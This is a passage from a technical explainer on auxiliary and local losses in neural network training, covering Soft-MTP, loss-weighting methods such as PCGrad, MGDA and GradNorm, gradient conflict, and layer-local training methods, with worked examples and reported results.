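Whether it should perform better depends on how good the main head is. Suppose q is exactly right, and the three tokens occur 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time in this context. The residual is then (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) when the first token occurs, (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) when the second does, and (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) when the third does. Weighted by how often each token occurs, these average to zero, so the residual adds only noise to the training updates. If q is wrong, the average is not zero, and the residual also contains a useful correction. Teoh argues that this correction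 shrinks as models improve, while the noise from seeing one token at a time does not.

Teoh's measurements partly support this. In models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the residual's signal-to-noise ratio was 4.1 to 4.6 times lower than the self-distillation part's, and the gap grew with model size. Yet the residual made up about 80 per cent of the MTP gradient reaching the trunk. When he moved the trunk's output vectors a small step along each part, the self-distillation step lowered the next-token loss and the residual step raised it. This shows gradient conflict at the top of the trunk, though he notes that the actual change in training also depends on the optimizer.

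### Removing the residual

Computing the self-distillation loss directly means holding two full sets of vocabulary probabilities in memory. Teoh's method, Soft-MTP, gets the same gradient from the two cross-entropy losses that training already computes. If h is the main head's input at some position and h′ is the extra head's input for the same target token, he replaces h in the main loss with

h + stopgrad(h′) − h′

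The last two terms cancel, so the prediction doesn't change. But the stop-gradient blocks only one of them, so the main loss sends −(q − y) back to the extra head. Adding this to the ordinary p − y leaves p − q. In the example, (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) plus (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) gives (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The y terms cancel exactly because both heads use the same output matrix, which is still trained on the true tokens. Gradient projection also handles conflicting losses, but it changes a gradient's direction, whereas Soft-MTP removes a known component.

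Teoh trained each model on about 31.5 billion tokens, with three sequential heads. The table gives average accuracy on a set of general benchmarks, without any further training:

| Parameters | Next token only | Standard MTP | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 47.42 | 46.84 | 46.91 |
| 332 million | 50.79 | 50.38 | 50.46 |
| 689 million | 54.79 | 54.47 | 55.01 |
| 1.2 billion | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |

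Soft-MTP beat standard MTP at every size and beat ordinary training at the two larger ones. After further training on mathematics, the largest Soft-MTP model solved 49.7 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 48.6 for standard MTP and 47.7 for ordinary training. On HumanEval, with 64 attempts per problem, the figures were 43.9, 40.9 and 39.0. Drafting became about 1.5 per cent faster on average.

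These differences are small, and the results tables do not show how much scores vary across repeated runs. In Czinczoll and colleagues' experiments, repeated runs of the same method typically varied by about half a point on general benchmarks, as much as Soft-MTP's best gain in the table. The consistent direction across four sizes makes chance a less likely explanation, but the gains of less than 0.1 points at the two smaller sizes mean little.

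Soft-MTP also makes the model worse at its main task, though less so than standard MTP. On held-out text from the training collection, the largest model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token (lower is better), was 10.57 with ordinary training, 10.74 with Soft-MTP and 10.89 with standard MTP. Teoh gave the MTP loss a weight of 1, much higher than DeepSeek's 0.3 and 0.1, which probably made standard MTP look worse. But in the 332-million-parameter model, he also tried weights down to 0.25, and Soft-MTP did better than standard MTP at each one.

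The extra heads also slow training. On Teoh's hardware, the 1.2-billion-parameter model processed about 62,900 tokens a second with ordinary training and 49,700 with Soft-MTP. In the same time, the ordinary model could have read about 26 per cent more text, which might have closed the gap. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* raises the same objection to DeepSeek's own comparison, which leaves out the extra training time. A developer who wants the draft heads anyway has already accepted slower training, so Soft-MTP is a small change worth testing on a larger model.

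## Setting loss weights when objectives pull in different directions

Published auxiliary weights vary widely, and a value that suits one network may not suit another. The simplest way to choose a weight is to train the network with several fixed values and keep the one that scores best on the main task, measured on validation data set aside for choosing settings. If people will rely on the readable output, the designer can first discard any weight that leaves that output too inaccurate.

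Whether an extra loss helps can depend on its weight. In *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) trained networks to estimate depth in street scenes and label every pixel. The depth error ranged from 0.573 to 0.664 pixels depending on the fixed loss weights, compared with 0.640 for a network trained on depth alone.

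Before trying any weights, the designer should check the scales of the losses. If a depth loss is a squared error, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000, and a weight that worked before will make it dominate the other losses. The designer should also measure the gradients, because they determine how the network changes. *D2ML* (2026), a paper on screening small molecules, describes an exploratory run with three tasks. The task that contributed most of the total loss supplied only 14.5 per cent of the summed gradient lengths in the shared layers. Lowering that task's weight because its loss looked large would have further reduced a gradient contribution that was already less than half of an equal share.

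### Lowering the weight during training

An auxiliary loss may be most useful early on, while the hidden layers are still forming their features. A simple schedule lowers its weight in a straight line:

λ_t = λ₀ · (1 − t/T)

where t is the current training step and T is the last one. Wang, Lee and colleagues did something similar with their image classifiers.

In the earlier two-weight network, when a was held at 2, a constant λ of 0.5 left w at 1.94 instead of 2, the value that minimizes the main loss. If λ falls to zero and training continues long enough, w returns to 2. In a large network, the early auxiliary loss may still have a lasting effect, because it can lead training to a different one of the many solutions that fit the main target.

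Reducing λ to zero is risky if anyone needs the head's transcripts. Once λ reaches zero, the head stops learning while the layers beneath it keep changing, so the transcripts can get worse. The designer can stop lowering λ at a small positive value, or put a stop-gradient in front of the head and keep training the head.

### What a gradient conflict means

Two losses have a gradient conflict when their gradients on shared parameters have a negative dot product, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart. Researchers often report the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

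Suppose two shared weights have a main gradient g_m = (3, 1) and an auxiliary gradient g_a = (−2, 2). Their dot product is 3 · (−2) + 1 · 2 = −4, and the cosine is −4 / (√10 · √8) ≈ −0.45, so they conflict. Training on the weighted sum moves the weights by −η(g_m + λg_a), where η is a small step size. To first order, meaning that the step is too short for the slopes to change along the way, the losses change by

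main: −η(10 − 4λ)

auxiliary: −η(8λ − 4)

The main loss falls when λ is below 2.5 and the auxiliary loss falls when λ is above 0.5, so both fall between those values despite the conflict. The conflict still slows the main loss, which falls by 6η at λ = 1, compared with 10η without the auxiliary loss.

Gradients also conflict when training has successfully balanced the two objectives. When training on the weighted sum has converged, the total gradient on the shared weights is zero, so g_m = −λg_a, and the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. A cosine near −1 late in training may therefore just be a sign of convergence.

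Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, agree that conflict does no harm by itself, but argue that it becomes harmful when the gradients also differ greatly in length and curvature is high. The longer gradient then dominates the step. High curvature means that the slopes change quickly, so a step may lower the dominant loss by less than the gradient predicts and raise the other loss by more.

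### Projecting the conflict away

Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other one. If the dot product is negative, the main gradient becomes

g_m′ = g_m − (g_m · g_a / ‖g_a‖²) g_a

and the auxiliary gradient changes by the same formula with the roles swapped. In the example, g_m′ is (3, 1) + 0.5 · (−2, 2) = (2, 2), and g_a′ is (−2, 2) + 0.4 · (3, 1) = (−0.8, 2.4). PCGrad adds them to get (1.2, 4.4). This step lowers the main loss by 8η and the auxiliary loss by 6.4η, compared with 6η and 4η for the plain sum.

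PCGrad's step of (1.2, 4.4) equals 1.4g_m + 1.5g_a, so it is a weighted-sum step with λ ≈ 1.07 and a step size 1.4 times as large. The extra drop in the main loss comes entirely from the larger step, which a higher learning rate would also provide. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the losses at each step.

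With more than two losses, the result depends on the order of the projections, so PCGrad picks the order at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, notes that this randomness is important for good results and suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may therefore not always be right.

### Aiming for a Pareto optimum

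A model is Pareto optimal if no other model is at least as good on every loss and better on at least one. The set of such models is the Pareto front. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) applies the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which looks for a step that lowers every loss. For two losses, it finds the value of α between 0 and 1 that makes

‖αg_m + (1 − α)g_a‖²

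as small as possible, and steps against that combined gradient. In the example, α is 6/13 and the combined gradient is about (0.31, 1.54), which lowers both losses by the same amount, 2.46η. Finding α normally requires a separate gradient for each loss, but the paper also gives a cheaper approximation that uses gradients at the shared hidden layer.

MGDA is poorly suited to auxiliary losses because it stops as soon as no small step lowers both losses. In the two-weight network with a fixed at 2, every w from 1.5 to 2 is Pareto optimal. Starting from w = 0, MGDA stops at 1.5, where the output is 3 instead of 4. Starting from w = 3, it stops at 2, where the output is correct. The designer wants w = 2 every time, but MGDA's stopping point depends on the starting value of w.

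### Weighting by progress or by uncertainty

GradNorm, which Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, introduced, adjusts the weights so that the tasks learn at similar speeds. Let G_i be the length of the gradient of λ_iL_i on a shared layer, and Ḡ the average of these lengths. Let r_i be the fraction of its starting loss that task i still has, divided by the average fraction. GradNorm changes the weights to reduce

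Σ_i | G_i − Ḡ · r_i^α |

If the main loss has fallen to 50 per cent of its starting value and the auxiliary loss to 90 per cent, r is 0.71 for the main task and 1.29 for the auxiliary one. The designer chooses GradNorm's α, which is unrelated to MGDA's α. With α = 1, GradNorm adjusts the loss weights to bring the auxiliary gradient towards 1.8 times the length of the main one, and with α = 0, towards the same length.

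Chen and colleagues report that GradNorm matches or beats an exhaustive search over fixed weights with a fraction of the compute. But an auxiliary loss may fall slowly because its labels are noisy, and GradNorm with a positive α would then push the network harder to predict the noise.

Kendall and colleagues derive their weights from statistics instead. They treat each squared-error target as the network's prediction plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The negative log-likelihood of two such targets, leaving out constants, is

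L = L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

and training adjusts σ₁ and σ₂ along with the network. A noisier task gets a larger σ and so a smaller weight. Without the log terms, training could lower the total simply by making both σs enormous. For a cross-entropy loss, the corresponding term is roughly L₂/σ₂² + log σ₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ₁ to zero gives σ₁² = L₁, so each loss gets a weight of 1/(2L), where L is its current value. The cross-entropy version gives the same weight. A loss of 4 gets a weight of 0.125, and a loss of 0.01 gets a weight of 50. Changing units from metres to centimetres therefore no longer matters. But the formula uses no information about what the main task needs, and it raises the weight of an auxiliary task that the network has nearly solved.

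In the depth experiment, learned weights lowered the error to 0.533 pixels, better than any of the fixed weights. However, all the networks used the same learning rate, and the fixed weights added up to one while the learned weights didn't have to, so the learned version could also take larger steps. The improvement could therefore come from better balance, a better step size, or both. The method also needs a probability model for each loss. *When Losses Align* (2026) leaves it out of a comparison because the paper's mixture of losses had no consistent probability model.

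In the example with gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 2), the methods that use gradients choose nearly the same balance:

| Method | Auxiliary weight relative to the main weight |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.00 |
| PCGrad | 1.07 |
| GradNorm, aiming for equal gradient lengths | 1.12 |
| MGDA | 1.17 |

These methods can differ much more when one gradient is far larger than the other, but with two losses, each method still only sets a λ and a step size. They also treat both losses as goals in their own right.

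### Using the auxiliary gradient only when it agrees

*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) prioritizes the main task. At each step, its method computes the cosine between the main and auxiliary gradients on the shared layers. These layers train on both gradients when the cosine is positive and on the main gradient alone when it is negative. The auxiliary head keeps learning either way, so a negative cosine acts like a temporary stop-gradient. In the example, this rule drops the auxiliary gradient, and the main loss falls by the full 10η.

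The paper proves that, with small enough steps, the rule brings training to a point where no small change to the parameters improves the main loss. A constant λ doesn't guarantee this. The paper doesn't claim that the rule gets there faster, and it gives counterexamples in which the rule slows learning.

In one test, the main task was to recognize handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to recognize rotated ones. With a rotation of 90 degrees, the error on the main task was 2.17 per cent when trained alone, 2.41 with the auxiliary loss always on and 2.26 with the rule. At 45 degrees, the figures were 2.15, 2.36 and 2.10. The rule removed some of the harm at 90 degrees and all of it at 45, but produced little further benefit, and its differences from training on the main task alone are within the variation between runs.

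The rule helped more when an auxiliary loss was useful early and harmful later. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect rewards in a small grid world partly by imitating a teacher trained in a version with extra rewards. After 10,000 steps, the agent averaged about 3 points with the rule, compared with about 1 point with constant imitation or no teacher. When the teacher was perfect, though, the rule did worse than adding the losses, because noisy gradient estimates repeatedly caused it to discard helpful imitation updates.

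The baselines in these experiments used a constant weight of 1 or a plain sum, with no search for a better value. A smaller constant weight might have avoided much of the harm on the rotated digits. The rule also accounts only for each step's immediate effect, and Du and colleagues concede that a step that raises the main loss now may build features that lower it later. *Adaptive Transfer Learning on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) replaces the on-off rule with a small model that learns the auxiliary weights from the cosine, the loss value and the type of task. This is more flexible but adds another model to train.

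### Do these methods beat fixed weights?

Two studies in 2022 tested this and found that they mostly don't. Kurin and colleagues compared several methods with adding the losses at equal weights, and gave every method ordinary protection against overfitting, such as dropout and a penalty on large network weights. The table gives results on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces in which the network predicts 40 attributes.

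| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90.90 | 287 |
| PCGrad | 90.93 | 10,150 |
| MGDA | 90.22 | about 700 |
| New random weights at every step | 90.99 | about 305 |

With three runs each, the margins of error overlap for all of these methods except MGDA, which does worse. PCGrad takes about 35 times as long because it computes a separate gradient for each of the 40 losses. Over 50 passes, that means nearly six days instead of four hours. The good result for random weights casts doubt on claims that a sophisticated weighting rule explains a small gain. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) therefore treats random weights as a key baseline.

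Kurin and colleagues also tested the methods on Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm learns tasks such as opening a door. Yu and colleagues had reported a large advantage for PCGrad in reinforcement learning. But after Kurin and colleagues stabilized training, partly by putting the rewards of different tasks on a common scale, no method significantly beat equal weights on either 10 or 50 tasks.

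Their explanation is that the specialized methods act as regularizers. Without dropout or a weight penalty, those methods delayed overfitting on CelebA, but the equal-weights network did about as well when its training was stopped earlier. They call this a partial explanation and don't rule out settings where equal weights fail.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned fixed loss weights. They trained small Transformers to translate English into French and either Chinese, German or Romanian. For each pair of target languages, they tried nine ways of dividing the training examples between the two, which has the same average effect as weighting the losses. They trained a model with each division at six learning rates, for a total of 54 models per pair.

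Models trained with different fixed weights formed a curve when their loss on one language was plotted against their loss on the other. PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and the other methods produced results on that same curve, so they did no better than fixed weights. In most of the runs examined, the weights these methods chose hardly changed during training.

Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. Tuning the loss weights to a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages at once. The specialized methods, which balance the weights automatically, set them nearly equal and did clearly worse.

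Xin and colleagues also found that a deeper network made better use of the extra computing time MGDA requires. Computing separate gradients for MGDA cut the training speed from 11.5 steps a second to 4.8. A network four times as deep, trained with fixed loss weights, ran at 5.5 steps a second and improved results in both languages.

Poor tuning probably explains many of the earlier reported gains. Published error rates for MGDA on CelebA range from 8.25 to 10.82 per cent, a far wider spread than the gap between methods in either 2022 study. However, Kurin and colleagues note that several papers reported validation results instead of test results. Xin and colleagues simulated researchers who each try only three learning rates. The choice of those three rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as the random starting weights. Repeating an experiment with different starting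 weights is therefore not enough to show that one method beats another.

The two studies had different results for equal weights on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the loss for labelling pixels is about ten times the loss for depth. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights did as well as the specialized methods. In Xin and colleagues' tests, most of the best compromises had less than a fifth of the total weight on pixel labelling. One reason for the difference may be that Kurin and colleagues could select a different saved version of the network for each measure of success, which hides some of the trade-off between tasks. Xin and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to a designer who has to ship one network.

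Neither study tested a readable output from an intermediate layer, and in both, performance on every task mattered. Xin and colleagues' largest translation model had only 187 million parameters. Their results are still a good reason to require that any new method be compared with a tuned fixed weight.

### What fixed weights can miss

A weighted sum with positive weights always has a Pareto-optimal minimum, but some Pareto-optimal models may not minimize any weighted sum. Suppose training could produce three models:

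| Model | Main loss | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| C | 4.0 | 1.0 |

No other model beats B on both losses. But with equal weights, A and C each average 2.5 while B averages 2.8, and with any other weights, either A or C has an even lower weighted average. B is the right choice if the designer needs the lowest possible main loss with an auxiliary loss below 3, but searching over weights will never find it.

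*AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges this gap but points to several large studies in which fixed weights matched or outperformed more complex methods. It regards the compute needed to find good weights as the main open problem, and proposes a way to find them within a single training run. Xin and colleagues also say their own search takes too much compute for routine use, and the amount needed grows quickly with the number of losses.

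*When Losses Align* supports the same reading. It introduces a method for setting many loss weights when pretraining a network on sequences of events. On average, the method beat equal weights, GradNorm, MGDA and PCGrad, but only matched weights from an automated search. That is useful if the method takes less computing than the search, but it isn't evidence that changing the weights during training can produce models that fixed weights can't.

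### Finding out whether the auxiliary loss is the problem

When a network with an auxiliary loss performs badly, a designer can look for the cause in this order, starting with the tests that assume least:

1. Train on the main loss alone, with a properly tuned learning rate and several random starts. If the main score is no better than with the auxiliary loss, the auxiliary loss isn't what is holding the network back.
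2. Try a wide range of weights, such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, and retune the learning rate for the promising ones. If a small weight helps and a large one hurts, the problem is solved.
3. If every weight hurts, measure the cosine between the gradients separately for each shared layer, averaged over many batches of examples. For comparison, measure the cosine between main-loss gradients from different batches, which shows how much disagreement comes from noise. If the conflict is mostly in the upper shared layers, try attaching the head lower down.
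4. Give the auxiliary task more layers of its own, for example with a deeper head, so that fewer layers have to serve both losses. If the main score recovers, sharing those layers was probably the cause.

The fourth test needs its own control. *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks* (2021) points out that methods which split the parameters between tasks usually also change how training updates those parameters, so it's hard to tell which change helped. The designer should keep the same optimizer and update schedule, and compare the result with a fully shared network of about the same size.

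## Training each block on its own local loss

Gradient conflict arises because two losses train the same weights. A designer can rule it out by cutting the network into blocks, putting a stop-gradient at each cut and giving each block its own loss. For a network with K blocks, F₁ to F_K, input x and target y,

h₁ = F₁(x)

h_k = F_k(stopgrad(h_{k−1})) for k = 2, …, K

L_k = ℓ(g_k(h_k), y)

where g_k is the head on block k. The last head is the network's ordinary output layer, so L_K is the main loss. Training minimizes the sum of all the L_k, but each L_k is a local loss, which changes only the weights in F_k and g_k. In plain gradient descent, multiplying a local loss by λ now only changes how fast its block learns.

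In deep supervision, the gradient of the main loss still reaches every layer, and the extra heads add to it. When each block trains only on its own local loss, the first block receives no gradient from the blocks above it, so it isn't trained to make its output useful to them.

### What the cut saves and what it costs

In ordinary training, the first block can't update its weights until the data have gone through every later block and the gradient has come back. The computer has to store the values from every layer in the meantime. With local losses, a block still has to wait for its input, but it can update as soon as it has computed its own loss, and then free the memory that held its values. If the blocks are on different machines, traffic between them halves, because hidden values go forward and no gradients come back.

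The drawback is that later layers can't correct earlier ones. Suppose the input has three yes-or-no features, a, b and c, where a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. The right answer is "yes" exactly when a and b differ, and c matches the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If the first block has a linear head, a and b don't help that head, because no weighted sum of them predicts whether they differ. The local loss therefore rewards the block only for passing on c. If the block drops a and b, the finished network can't do better than 80 per cent, however many layers follow. In end-to-end training, a later layer could learn to compare a and b, and its gradient would push the first block to keep both.

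### Predicting the gradient before it arrives

One way to avoid the wait without giving up the main loss is to guess its gradient. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, attached a small model to each layer for this purpose:

1. The layer computes its output, h, and passes it on.
2. The small model predicts the gradient of the main loss with respect to h. This prediction is the synthetic gradient.
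3. The layer updates its weights immediately, using the prediction.
4. When a better estimate of the gradient comes back from the layer above, the small model trains to reduce the squared difference between the two.

If every layer has such a model, the "better estimate" is only the next layer's synthetic gradient sent back through one layer, yet training remained stable. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer convolutional network had an error of 15.7 per cent with backpropagation and 38.1 per cent when its hidden layers received no gradient. With synthetic gradients, the error was 19.5 per cent, or 16.4 per cent when the small models also received the correct label.

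The predictions were poor. In tests on handwritten digits, the average cosine similarity between the synthetic and true gradients was only slightly above zero. *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces* (Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues, 2017) proves that the method converges for linear networks. It also reports that the method produces very different hidden representations from backpropagation, so similar accuracy is no evidence that two networks work the same way internally.

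Synthetic gradients can also replace gradients from later time steps, whereas HRM's stop-gradients between rounds block those gradients without replacing them. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a recurrent network to repeat a sequence of characters, with true gradients going back only three steps. Adding synthetic gradients increased the longest task it could handle from 5 steps to 33.

### One layer at a time on ImageNet

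In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) used the main loss to train only the end of the network. They trained the first layer with a classifier on top, froze the layer, replaced the classifier with a second layer and a new classifier, and repeated this for each later layer. They did not train the whole network together afterwards.

With minimal linear heads, an eight-layer network reached a top-1 accuracy of 58.1 per cent on ImageNet. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, reached 56.5 per cent. Adding two convolutional layers to each head worked much better. With them, VGG-11, a standard 11-layer network, reached 67.6 per cent when trained layer by layer, compared with 67.9 per cent when trained end to end. Averaging the predictions of all the heads raised the layer-by-layer accuracy to 70.1 per cent.

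The deeper heads avoided a problem also seen in ResNet-18, where simple auxiliary classifiers lowered accuracy. With linear heads, the early layers quickly became good at separating the classes, but the later layers then improved less. With deeper heads, accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended higher. VGG-11 was already an old design, though, and the best end-to-end network in the paper's comparison, a 152-layer ResNet, reached 78.3 per cent.

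Nøkland and Eidnes (2019), in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, kept simple heads and changed the target. Each layer has an ordinary classification loss and a second loss that compares images in pairs:

L = (1 − β) · L_class + β · ‖S(H) − S(Y)‖²

S(H) contains the correlation between the features of every pair of images in a batch, and S(Y) contains the correlation between their labels. With ten classes, the target correlation is 1 for two images of the same class and about −0.11 for any other pair. The loss thus encourages similar features for images of the same class without requiring a linear layer to predict the class.

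On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer network had an error of 5.99 per cent with end-to-end training, 8.40 with the classification loss alone, 7.16 with the pairwise loss alone and 5.58 with both. Nøkland and Eidnes ran each experiment once and chose the network designs and settings to suit the combined loss, so its lead over end-to-end training is weak evidence that local training is better. The results still suggest that well-chosen local losses can come close to end-to-end training on small images.

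### Keeping information that later blocks need

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, looked for the cause of the remaining gap. They cut a 32-layer ResNet into more and more blocks and measured its error on CIFAR-10, which was 7.37 per cent with end-to-end training:

| Blocks | Linear heads (%) | Deeper heads (%) | Deeper heads and reconstruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
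| 2 | 10.30 | 8.69 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 16.07 | 11.48 | 8.64 |
| 8 | 21.19 | 14.17 | 11.40 |
| 16 | 24.59 | 16.21 | 14.23 |

They then froze the networks with linear heads and trained two new models on each layer's output, one to rebuild the picture and one to name its class. In the end-to-end network, the picture became harder to rebuild from layer to layer but the class stayed equally easy to recover, so the network was discarding only information irrelevant to the class. In the networks trained block by block, both became harder to recover within the first few blocks, as the example with a, b and c predicts. The measurement depends on how good the new models are, so some of the "lost" information may still be present but hard to extract.

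Their remedy, InfoPro, adds a loss on a decoder that has to reconstruct the input image from the block's output:

L_k = λ₁ · L_reconstruct + λ₂ · L_class

The reconstruction loss rewards a block for keeping details that its own classifier can't use. As the table shows, it helps most with four blocks. With 16 blocks, the error was 12.75 per cent even in the best version, which replaces the classification loss with a contrastive one.

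InfoPro is more practical with only two blocks. On ImageNet, it cut the memory needed to train a 152-layer ResNet from 26.3 to 15.5 gigabytes per processor, with an error of 21.45 per cent instead of 21.60, and training took 8.7 per cent longer. But gradient checkpointing also saves memory, by storing only some layers' values and recomputing the rest when they are needed to calculate the gradient. In a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, checkpointing cut memory by 58 per cent and made training 27.5 per cent longer, with no change to the result. InfoPro with four blocks saved slightly more memory and made training only 13.4 per cent longer, but the error rose from 6.50 to 6.93 per cent. Someone who only needs to fit a network into memory should probably try checkpointing first.

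Leaving the class label out of the local loss is another way to keep information. In Greedy InfoMax, which Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, introduced, each block learns from unlabelled images cut into overlapping patches. Given its output z_t for one patch, the block has to pick out its output for a patch further down the same image, z_{t+k}, from a set that also contains random patches:

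L = −log [ f(z_{t+k}, z_t) / Σ_j f(z_j, z_t) ]

Here f scores how well two outputs match, and the sum runs over the whole set. Features such as the lighting or the object in the picture help with this, because nearby patches share them.

They split a 50-layer ResNet into three blocks, trained each block on its own contrastive loss using the STL-10 image collection, and then trained a linear classifier on the resulting features. Accuracy was 81.9 per cent, against 80.5 for end-to-end training with a similar loss. The end-to-end figure varied by about three points between runs, so the two methods were about equal. When the targets were class labels instead, splitting the network reduced accuracy from 71.4 to 65.2 per cent, so whether splitting did harm depended on the local target. Both figures for training with class labels are lower partly because few of the images have labels.

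### Forward-Forward

All of these methods still use backpropagation within a block or its head. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. Each layer has a "goodness" score, such as the sum of its squared outputs. Training adjusts the layer's weights to raise goodness on positive data and lower it on negative data, as *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes. For example, a picture of a 7 could be a positive example when combined with the label "7" and a negative one when combined with the label "3".

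*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that training with the Forward-Forward algorithm amounts to fitting a series of networks with one hidden layer each. This resembles the simplest version of Belilovsky and colleagues' method, except that the output weights are fixed. The paper also describes a newer variant that doesn't need negative examples.

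*Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) reports results comparable to backpropagation on data other than images, but leaves more complex language tasks to future work. A fixed head seriously limits accuracy, given how much the other methods improved with better heads. The algorithm is more interesting as a model of learning in the brain, where a backward pass seems implausible.

### Local losses in language-model pretraining

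Most of this evidence comes from image classification. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) tested local losses on language models with about 125 million and 400 million parameters in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*. They split each model into two or four blocks of equal depth and trained every block to predict the next token. They trained the smaller models on about 2.7 billion tokens and the larger ones on about 7.5 billion, or 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently.

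They measured the cross-entropy of the finished model on text it hadn't seen, in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. End-to-end training gave 2.771 nats per token for the smaller model and 2.418 for the larger one. The table shows how much worse the cut models were:

| Heads | 125M, two blocks | 125M, four blocks | 400M, two blocks | 400M, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | +0.046 | +0.132 | +0.041 | +0.112 |
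| With a Transformer layer | +0.028 | +0.078 | +0.032 | +0.075 |
| The same, with MTP on the first block | +0.017 | +0.074 | +0.027 | +0.062 |

The 400-million-parameter model's perplexity rose from about 11.2 to 12.6 in the worst case, with four blocks and simple heads, and to 11.5 in the best. Going from two blocks to four more than doubled the gap for every kind of head.

With four blocks, the gap was smaller in the larger model. Local training may get better with scale, or the gap may have shrunk because each block was twice as deep, since the larger model has 24 layers instead of 12. With two blocks, two of the three gaps were slightly larger in the larger model. Two model sizes are too few to predict how well local training would work at the size of a commercial model.

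When every block trained on next-token prediction, the last three of the four blocks barely improved on the first block's loss. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia: each block learns to predict the next token on its own and does little to prepare features for the blocks above. They note that these results are consistent with lost information but don't prove it. They also cite a proof by Allen-Zhu and Li that, for certain classes of functions, layer-by-layer training can't match joint training, because only the higher layers' gradients can correct the lower layers' errors.

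Adding a Transformer layer to each head closed 22 to 41 per cent of the gap. The extra layer improved every block's predictions by a similar amount, so the later blocks still added little. Two methods for images, MAN and AugLocal, build parts of the later network into the heads. This requires extra communication or computation, which loses some of the benefit of splitting the network.

### Looking ahead only at the first cut

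Moon and colleagues found that an MTP head, which in their setup predicted the next two tokens, helped on the first block but hurt when they put one on every block except the last. In the larger model with four blocks, the gap was 0.075 nats without MTP, 0.062 with MTP on the first block and 0.086 with MTP on the first three. Their explanation is that the first block's broader features help the many layers above it, while a block near the end loses some next-token accuracy and has too few layers above it to benefit. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

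They also tried a contrastive loss like that of Greedy InfoMax, in which each block had to pick out its own later hidden vectors from a set of candidates. This target had preserved useful information in a convolutional image network, but it failed badly in a Transformer. A Transformer's hidden vectors contain each token's position, so when all the candidates came from one text, the blocks could find the right one from position alone. The model's final loss got stuck at about 7.25 nats. With candidates from different texts and an added next-token loss, the blocks could still take a shortcut by combining position with rough cues about which document a vector came from. The gap was 0.154 nats with only two blocks, worse than with simple heads and four blocks.

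### Memory saved and computation added

At 400 million parameters, the whole model took 29.2 gibibytes of memory, while one of four blocks and its head took at most 14.5 to 15.8, depending on the head. This comparison overstates the benefit for anyone with several machines, because ordinary training can also spread a model's layers across them. The advantage specific to local losses is that the machines don't have to send gradients back to one another.

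The heads require a lot of computation because each one has to score the entire vocabulary. With four blocks, they added 27 to 48 per cent to the training computation for the larger model and 57 to 97 per cent for the smaller one, excluding the version with MTP on three blocks. In the smaller model, a head with a Transformer layer took more computation to train than the three-layer block beneath it.

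Moon and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, although the end-to-end model used less computation. With equal computation, it could have read more text, which would probably have widened the gap. They trained each configuration only once, and their estimate of random variation, about 0.0025 nats, comes from a single pair of identical runs. The larger gaps are much larger than that, but the 0.004-nat benefit of first-block MTP in the smaller model with four blocks is not. They ran all the blocks in step and didn't measure whether separate updates would save time.

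Laskin and colleagues did examine training time in an earlier study, which Moon and colleagues summarize. In a Transformer with 6 million parameters, local updates reached a modest loss target with about a quarter of the sequential computation that backpropagation needed, but their final loss was worse. Local training may therefore suit someone who needs a usable model quickly more than someone who wants the best model from a given amount of text.

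### Blocks that remove noise from the answer

In all the methods with local losses so far, a block needs the output of the block below it during training. Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025), in *DiffusionBlocks*, removed this dependence by borrowing from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. Each block gets its own range of noise levels and the loss

L_b = E[ w(σ) · ℓ( F_b(x, y + σε), y ) ]

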